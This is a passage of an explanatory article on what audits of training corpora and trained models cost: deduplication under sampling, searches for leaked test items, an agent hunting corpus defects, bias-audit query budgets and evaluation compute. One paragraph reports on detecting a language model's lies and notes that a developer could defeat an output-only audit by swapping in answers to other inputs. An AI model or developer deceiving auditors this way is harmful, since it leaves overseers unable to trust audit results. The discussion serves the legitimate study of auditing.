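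The model's real false-alarm rate on WuDao can't be that high, because it flagged only 0.5% of the tokens. But many of those flags could be mistakes. One of WuDao's "adult" tokens is a medical phrase about erectile dysfunction, and in the ROOTS corpus, the name of the United Nations' web television service counts as "video" pollution. The gap between OSCAR and WuDao is far too large for such mistakes to explain, but the ranking of the five cleanest corpora, which all fall between 0.5% and 0.75%, is unreliable.

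### Counting every document for a few hundred dollars

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) analysed ten corpora in full, a total of more than 35 terabytes of text. They used one rented machine with 224 processors, plus a separate search engine. Each processor counted items in its own part of the corpus, and the program then added up the results.

Finding duplicates is harder because the program has to compare documents in different parts of the corpus. C4 has 365 million documents, and holding them all in memory would take more than 800 gigabytes. The program instead computes a short fingerprint of each text and looks for repeated fingerprints. At 16 bytes each, the fingerprints for C4 take about 6 gigabytes. The search for duplicates took less than nine minutes and cost $1.40.

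The analyses of C4 took 47 hours and cost $443 in total, excluding the search engine. The most expensive, at $110.50, measured the average sentiment of sentences that mention a gender, race or religion. For some corpora, Elazar and colleagues ran this analysis on a 10% sample, which is reasonable because a sample can estimate an average well.

Label errors remain even when every item is counted. A search for phone numbers in the captions of LAION-2B-en found 14.7 million matches, but only 7 of the 100 that the researchers checked by hand were real, which implies a total of about 1 million (95% interval 0.5 to 2 million). Their toxicity classifier flagged 1.09% of the captions, about three times the rate Birhane and colleagues found with a hate-speech classifier. Sampling error is negligible in both rates, so the difference must come from the classifiers and their definitions of harm.

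### Why a 1% sample loses the duplicates

Of the 930 million documents in RedPajama, an open corpus, 459.5 million (49%) have at least one exact copy in the corpus. These documents form 218.9 million groups of identical texts, an average of 2.1 documents per group, so at least 90% of the groups must be pairs.

Suppose an auditor keeps each document with a probability of 1%. The chance of keeping both copies of a pair is

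0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

If all the duplicates were pairs, the corpus would have about 230 million pairs, and the sample would include both documents from about 23,000 of them. Those 46,000 documents would make up 0.5% of a sample of 9.3 million. Larger groups of duplicates would raise that figure to no more than about 3%. An auditor who reported the sample's duplication rate as the corpus's would understate it by a factor of at least 16.

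If a text occurs k times and the auditor keeps a share f of the documents, the chance of finding it at least once is 1 − (1 − f)^k. The chance of seeing that it repeats is lower.

| Copies in the full corpus | Chance that a 1% sample has at least one | Chance that it has at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 99.95% |

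A 1% sample would therefore easily reveal RedPajama's most repeated document, which occurs 213,922 times. It would miss nearly all the pairs.

The auditor could recover the total by multiplying the 23,000 surviving pairs by 10,000 if every group were a pair, but not when groups vary in size. The most repeated document alone forms about 23 billion pairs, a hundred times as many as all the two-copy groups together.

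Sampling documents and searching for their copies in the full corpus works much better. If an auditor drew 10,000 documents at random from RedPajama and compared their fingerprints with those of all the others, the estimate would be within about one percentage point of 49%.

The same problem affects one of the Chinese results. Zhang and colleagues found 106,671 polluted tokens, 96.4% of which appeared in only one of the 11 corpora. If each sample recovers 77% of its corpus's tokens, a token shared by two corpora will appear in both samples only 59% of the time. The true share of tokens found in only one corpus is therefore likely to be lower than 96.4%, though sampling alone probably can't explain such a high figure.

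### Searching whole corpora for leaked test questions

Test questions in the training text can inflate a model's score. Elazar and colleagues searched four corpora for questions from 82 test datasets. Fifteen of the datasets had at least 5% of their questions in one of the corpora, and RedPajama contained all 500 questions from COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect. A single file can contain a whole test, and a 1% sample would miss that file 99 times out of 100.

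They used Elasticsearch, which keeps, for each word, a list of the documents that contain it. Such an index is expensive to run and takes up about twice as much space as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text.

The new tool builds on a suffix array, which lists every position in a text in alphabetical order of the characters that follow. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a program can find the first and last by repeatedly halving the range it searches, without reading the whole corpus. The tool stores only some of the list's entries, along with a compressed copy of the text. One machine indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days, and counting the occurrences of a short phrase then took less than half a second.

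Xu and colleagues took up to 1,000 items from each of 24 tests and searched for them in full corpora. They counted an item as leaked if at least 80% of its 50-character strings appeared in the corpus. In DCLM-baseline, 27.7% of questions from the knowledge test MMLU had leaked, as had 40.1% of the passages from SQuAD, a reading test. The SQuAD figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points because they sampled the test items, though not the corpus. A 1% sample of the corpus would have missed most strings that occur only a few times.

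One crawl isn't necessarily representative of others, even when auditors search all of it. Common Crawl's January 2025 release contained 2.7% of the SQuAD passages, but the February release contained 33.0%.

This search finds only exact matches, so it can miss a leaked question that someone has retyped with a few changes. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a "soft" pattern matcher that relaxes this requirement for corpora of this scale. Outsiders also depend on what the index's owners can share. According to the Allen Institute for AI's *Corpora* page, researchers can request search access to C4, RedPajama and two other corpora, but legal issues prevent the institute from offering it for LAION.

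### An agent that writes its own tests

Exact searches require auditors to know what they are looking for. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) tested whether a language model could find unknown defects. The test used the Slovak part of FineWeb2, which has 26.5 million documents. FineWeb2's makers applied one filtering recipe to more than a thousand languages.

The agent was Claude Sonnet 5 with eleven read-only tools. Each document it read used up one of 300 inspections, but database queries did not count toward that limit. Its instructions were to find how the corpus failed to match its description, with no mention of any kind of defect.

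In one run, the agent counted the documents on two free hosting services, read a sample of them, and wrote a rule that selected every page on those services. A query then counted exactly 1,408,437 documents, or 5.32% of the corpus. Šuppa and colleagues describe these pages as a machine-generated content farm. The existing filters had missed them because they looked like Slovak and weren't near-copies of one another.

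Three runs produced seven different rules. A native speaker then judged 12 to 21 documents per rule, mixed with random ones, without knowing which rule had selected them. A document counted as defective if it was junk or wasn't properly Slovak. For six rules, the defect rate was between 53% and 100%, compared with 8% for the random documents. The seventh rule, meant to find machine-translated pages, failed, with a defect rate of 7%.

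The human-judged sample also limits the precision of these results. The speaker judged 14 of 19 content-farm pages defective, which gives a 95% interval of 51% to 88%. The count of pages the rule selects is exact, but the estimate of how many are defective ranges from about 720,000 to 1.24 million.

### The same model with a fixed reading list

Šuppa and colleagues also gave the same model 300 documents chosen in advance, with no tools, and asked it to propose rules.

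| Method | Documents read | Validated rules | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 300 | 2 | $1.22 |
| Documents least confidently identified as Slovak | 300 | 4 | $1.03 |
| Documents on which language detectors disagreed | 300 | 2 | $1.16 |
| Documents with the most near-copies | 300 | 2 | $1.06 |
| Agent, run 1 | 197 | 2 | $2.21 |
| Agent, run 2 | 180 | 3 | $2.84 |
| Agent, run 3 | 173 | 3 | $2.45 |

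The best fixed sample produced one more validated rule than the best agent run, at less than half the cost. But that lead is small, and the researchers ran each fixed sample only once. The best fixed sample was tied with the agent at three rules until the researchers restored seven labels they had lost while tabulating the results. The agent also measured how much of the corpus each rule selected, which the researchers had to do themselves for the fixed samples.

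Random reading was enough to find the content farm, since 300 random documents would contain about 16 of its pages. Random reading is much weaker for rarer defects. If none of the 300 documents shows a defect, its rate in the corpus could still be up to 1%, by the rule of three. Only the agent produced validated rules for the larger of two groups of adult spam, and each of these rules selected 0.2% to 0.4% of the corpus, or about one document in 300. But the fixed sample of documents least confidently identified as Slovak led to a validated rule for the smaller group, which has 1,717 pages. A random sample of 300 would almost certainly have contained none of them.

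Duplicates are again much harder to find by sampling. The researchers checked the full main corpus with a test they wrote themselves and found 13 document identifiers that each occurred twice. A separate set of 28,720 documents had none. A random sample of that size from the main corpus would have about a 1 in 65,000 chance of including both copies of at least one identifier.

### What $2.21 to $2.84 pays for

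These prices cover only the model. The native speaker also labelled 255 documents for the whole study. At 30 seconds each, the labelling would take about two hours and probably cost more than the $7.50 spent on all three agent runs.

The agent also relied on earlier passes over the full corpus. Its rules run over the whole corpus in 0.7 seconds because they use web addresses, language predictions and counts of profane words already recorded for every document. These records are much like the labels developers compute when filtering text. Having the same model classify every document would cost about $90,000, or $12,000 at raw token prices. For a corpus without such records, an agent could work this cheaply only after at least a full scan of the text.

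Nobody knows how many defects the agent missed, because the speaker mainly checked documents that some rule had selected. Another run with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, cost $8.17 and proposed four new kinds of defect. The largest covers 903,273 apparently machine-translated pages on foreign websites, or 3.4% of the corpus. No one has validated it, but if it is real, it is the second-largest defect found so far, and all three cheaper runs missed it.

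## Bias tests on trained models: how many queries are enough

An auditor who tests a trained model instead of its training data can keep sending new queries until the budget runs out. A hundred queries are enough for a rough comparison of two groups on a yes-or-no question, but a precise comparison takes several thousand. With language models, the variety of prompts can matter more than the number of responses, and generating the responses sometimes takes more computation than the training being tested.

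### More queries or a look inside the model

Companies often refuse to let auditors see a model's internal workings, citing trade secrets and privacy. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much auditors lose without that access and tested whether other resources can make up for it.

The researchers train a neural network to do the auditor's job, then retrain it with different amounts of three resources: access, data and compute. Access ranges from seeing only the audited model's final answer to seeing the numbers inside each of its layers. Data is the number of queries. Compute is the number of parameters in the auditor's own network, so it doesn't include the work of running the audited model. The researchers record the auditor's error at every combination and draw curves through the combinations with equal error. If one curve includes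 both much access with few queries and little access with many queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

For the fairness test, they trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. Each classifier takes five numbers, one of which marks membership of one of two groups, and answers yes or no. The auditor has to estimate

gap = | share of yes answers in group 1 − share of yes answers in group 0 |

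The researchers trained some classifiers to keep this gap small and others to widen it, then measured each one's actual gap on 10,000 inputs. They trained the auditor's network on 1,155 of these classifiers and tested it on 253 others. For each estimate, the network received 4, 10, 50 or 100 queries, half from each group, and the classifier's responses to them.

| Resource | Smallest amount | Largest amount | Reduction in average error |
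|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (parameters in the auditor's network) | 500 | 200,000 | 2 to 10 percentage points |
| Data (queries per estimate), with at least 10,000 parameters | 4 | 100 | 4 to 10 points |
| Access | Final answer | All three hidden layers | 1 to 3 points |

With 4 or 10 queries, access to the classifier's inner layers helped by 1 to 2 points, whatever the size of the auditor's network. With 100 queries and a large network, the final answers alone gave quite accurate estimates. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the classifier's answers, so an auditor who sees enough of them gains little from also seeing the inner layers.

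Goyal and colleagues show the errors themselves only in plots and give no numerical exchange rate for this task. The simplest possible audit, which subtracts one group's share of yes answers from the other's, gives an idea of both. If each group's true share is 50% and the auditor splits n queries evenly, the average error is about

0.8 / √n

The average error is 8 percentage points with 100 queries, 11 with 50, 25 with 10 and nearly 40 with 4. An auditor with 100 queries could cut the error to 7 points with about 30 more, or to 5 with about 155 more. Access gave improvements of 1 to 3 points in the experiment, so matching them would not take many extra queries. An average error of one point would take about 6,400 queries in total.

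Access mattered most in the other two tasks. For detecting a language model's lies, 100 transcripts with access to one of the model's hidden layers were slightly more useful than 3,000 transcripts alone. An auditor who saw only final answers couldn't detect when a developer had swapped in the answer to a different input, so extra queries can replace access in a fairness audit only if the company returns the model's real answers.

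### Why the fairness results may not carry over

The count of 4 to 100 queries leaves out most of the data behind each estimate. The auditor's network learned the task from 1,155 similar classifiers with known gaps, and measuring those gaps took about 11.6 million predictions. Someone auditing a single commercial model has no comparable data.

This training probably also explains why extra queries reduced the network's error by only 4 to 10 points. After training on 1,155 gaps, the network can estimate a new one reasonably well from very few queries. Simple subtraction has a far larger error at 4 queries, and that error falls by about 30 points by 100 queries.

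Part of the benefit of compute comes from the network's design. For 100 queries, the main version takes 5,450 numbers as input, most of them distances between pairs of queries. Even a network one neuron wide has 5,457 parameters, well over the two smallest parameter budgets, and the 10,000-parameter version is only two neurons wide. Larger networks remove that bottleneck, but simple subtraction doesn't need a network. Each error in the main plots is also the lowest from 64 runs on the test classifiers, and a real auditor wouldn't know which run was best.

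The audited classifiers have only 865 parameters each, and the largest auditor network was about 230 times that size. Nobody could keep that ratio when auditing a large language model. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their three tasks don't represent all audits, and intend the method as a template for others to repeat on new tasks.

A query to one of these classifiers is also just five numbers, whereas a query to a language model must be written in words. The wording affects the answer, much as the list of labels affected the results for CLIP and OpenCLIP.

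### Two hundred responses under one prompt

In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) tested how an auditor should use a fixed number of queries. They gave eight language models 200 statements containing stereotypes about groups such as women, religious minorities and disabled people. They varied the task (for example, completing a sentence or rating agreement from 1 to 5), the model's assigned role, the perspective and the emotional tone.

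The comparison used 18 such conditions with 20 prompt templates each, for a total of 360 templates. Combining each template with 200 statements gave 72,000 responses per model. The model's reference score was the average of these responses, with each condition weighted equally. The researchers then simulated 10,000 small audits of each kind, and for each one they drew 200 of the existing responses per model.

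| Source of the 200 responses | Average error | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 statements under one template | 10.63 points | 20.6% |
| Random draw from all 72,000 | 1.86 points | 4.8% |
| All 18 conditions, with one template each | 1.75 points | 5.5% |

The one-template audit covers every statement, so its error comes entirely from which template the auditor happened to pick. Roughly, an audit with m templates and n responses has a standard error of

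SE = √( V_templates / m + V_responses / n )

V_templates is the variation in score between templates, and V_responses is the remaining variation between individual responses. More responses shrink only the second term. An error 5.7 times as large corresponds to a sample about 1/33 (1/5.7²) the size, so the 200 responses under one template were about as informative as six random ones.

Deliberately covering all 18 conditions was only slightly better than drawing responses at random. It reduced the average error by 6%, about as much as 26 extra random responses would, but ranked the models slightly less well. One likely reason is that it used only 18 templates, whereas a random draw of 200 responses includes about 154 different ones. An auditor who covered every condition and changed the template for each response might do better than with either method.

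These errors measure distance from the reference score, which depends on the conditions the researchers chose. Gan and colleagues didn't take the 18 conditions from records of real use, and they weighted them equally. If most people use a model under only one of these conditions, the average could be precise and still describe their experience badly.

A model's answer can change even when the wording of the prompt does not. In one study, the model's choice changed for 10.5% of the statements on average across three equivalent wordings of the same question, and for 6.3% across three identical prompts. Without the identical repeats, an auditor would attribute the full 10.5% to wording.

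The meaning of an answer can be uncertain too. In a separate test, each model had to choose an answer and explain it. Three of the eight models also acted as judges and decided by majority whether each explanation endorsed the stereotype. Their judgement conflicted with the chosen answer in 34.2% of 7,959 responses. More queries would give a more precise estimate of that rate, but wouldn't settle whether to measure bias by the chosen answer or by the judgement of the explanation.

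### What 1.9 billion data points made visible

At the other extreme, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) describes an audit with 1.9 billion data points, which the paper calls the largest to date. The audit tested whether a language model classifies the same sentence differently when only the name in it changes. If a sentence says that a country's funding claims collapsed when partners asked for proof, the right label is "not credible" whether the country is Sweden or Algeria.

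The total is the product of several much smaller numbers. The audit covered 984 politicians, 1,200 companies, and the world's countries and territories. Each kind of name had four tasks, with about 1,000 sentences per task. The audit ran every combination through 16 models in three languages with four styles of prompt. Politicians and companies alone account for about 1.7 billion data points.

A name scores zero if models treat it like the average name of its kind, and above zero if they give it more favourable labels. Scores are measured in standard deviations between names. Left-wing politicians scored higher than right-wing ones, and Western countries higher than those of the Global South.

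The audit's size helped most in revealing differences within these averages. Israel averaged +0.149 on three of the four country tasks but −0.427 on the fourth, which was about whether a country has broken international law. Finance companies scored +0.103 for the quality of their products and −0.139 for regulatory violations, while agricultural companies showed the opposite pattern. An audit with one task per kind of name would have missed these reversals.

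Confirming a particular reversal takes much less data. If a name's score varies by about one unit from sentence to sentence, roughly 50 sentences per task would detect Israel's gap of 0.576 four times in five, in one model and one language. But an auditor who doesn't know where to look has to check nearly 10,000 combinations of name and task. With a false alarm rate of one in twenty, about 500 would look unusual by chance. A larger audit allows a much stricter threshold while still detecting the real differences.

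The audit could also detect very small effects. Newer Qwen models had slightly larger biases than older ones of the same size (0.217 against 0.182), a difference of 0.054 standard deviations. About 5,400 independent observations per group would be enough to detect that. With 1.9 billion data points, almost any difference is statistically significant, so effect size is more informative than the p-value.

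Testing more sentences doesn't add models, however, so the sample for questions about models is still 16. This limits the support for the finding Elbouanani and colleagues report, that larger models are more biased. The same limit applies to the two OpenCLIP models.

Other errors remain however many queries an audit uses. The researchers note that small changes in phrasing can shift the scores, and that some differences between languages may come from translation. GPT-5.1 wrote all the sentence templates, so any patterns in its writing recur throughout the audit. The researchers checked the templates by comparing their scores with scores from real text, such as news articles and tweets. The correlations for two versions of Llama ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. But GPT-5.1 had also rewritten some of the real sentences to remove clues about the person or company, which may have made the two sets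 more alike.

The scores also don't separate prejudice from knowledge. A model might rate North Korea as less credible because of facts in its training data. That is still an error when the sentence alone determines the label, but calling it unfair requires a further argument.

A large audit can also contain reporting mistakes. The paper gives the same two averages, 0.346 for instruction-tuned models and 0.432 for base models, for two different measures. One of the effect sizes, 0.086, is the difference between those averages, so at least one of these results is probably wrong.

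The audit left out closed models such as GPT and Gemini because so many queries would have cost too much. Each model it tested answered about 119 million queries. At 200 tokens a query and an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $24,000 per model, or about $1,200 with 50 sentences per task instead of 1,000.

### When testing takes more than training

One forward pass over all of CLIP's training data would have taken about 1% of the computation used to train the model. But testing can take more computation than training when the training run is short and the testing is thorough.

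Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, studied whether a language model can improve at mathematics by training on its own answers. They started from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and gave each version about 270 training steps of eight examples. In the main experiment, they tested each version on 1,163 problems at four points, with 128 answers per problem each time:

1,163 × 128 × 4 = 595,456 answers

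The training steps processed about 2,160 examples, counting repeats, which is equivalent to about 6,500 forward passes at three per example. If the examples and the test answers were of similar length, testing took roughly 90 times as much computation as the training steps. The model also generated 3,000 to 6,000 answers as possible training material, and counting those answers as part of training lowers the ratio to about 50 or 60. Neither ratio includes Qwen3-8B's original training, which took far more computation than the whole study.

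Xu and colleagues put the cost of the study at $3,171 for 3.44 million generated answers and all the training. The three main runs accounted for $1,465 of that.

The researchers needed many answers per problem because they wanted to know which problems the model had gained or lost, not just its average score. With one answer per problem, a model seems to change even without any training between tests. When they tested the same model twice on 200 problems this way, it appeared to lose nine and gain six. With 128 answers per problem, it appeared to lose one and gain none. Some of the variation came from how the server groups requests, which can change an answer even at settings meant to produce identical answers.

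The 1,163 problems were especially sensitive to random variation because the researchers had chosen ones that the model solved about half the time. With 128 answers per problem, the standard error of a 50% success rate is 4.4 percentage points. After the first test, they therefore changed a problem's status only if its success rate rose to at least 59% or fell below 41%. In an untrained model, 18.9% of these problems appeared to change when judged by single answers, compared with 0.8% under the stricter rule.

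The extra testing showed losses that were not visible in the average. One version, trained on its own correct answers, improved its average score by 5.6 points. It did better on 149 problems but worse on 106. An untrained model tested the same number of times typically did better on ten and worse on eight.

Testing the classifiers also took more computing time than training them in the fairness experiment by Goyal and colleagues. Training 13,200 small classifiers, in eight sets of 1,650, took 754 processor-hours. Preparing the collections of queries took more than 10,000 processor-hours, and training the auditor's networks took another 1,930 GPU-hours. One audit would take far less, since these totals cover every combination of resources in the experiment.

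Agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, are expensive to test because each task can involve many steps. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites costs of several hundred dollars for one run through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and more than $2,200 for the most expensive model on a version with images. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested agents on AI research tasks, the average cost per task ranged from $3.90 for LongCat-2.0 to $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 cost $16.50 per task and scored nearly as well as Opus (0.772 against 0.790).

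At those prices, measuring a success rate near 50% to within five percentage points, which takes about 384 tasks, would cost about $1,500 with the cheapest of these models and $34,500 with the most expensive. OpenAI's bias check used 10,000 faces, which CLIP could have processed in about a minute on one processor. Testing Opus on the same number of tasks would cost about $900,000.

*EarlyEval* proposes saving money by predicting whether an agent will succeed and stopping the run early. In tests on three benchmarks, this greatly reduced the number of steps while largely preserving each agent's success rate and rank. A bias auditor would also have to check that the predictions are equally accurate for every group. If the predictions wrongly indicate failure more often when a task involves a woman's name, for example, the audit will show a gap that doesn't exist.
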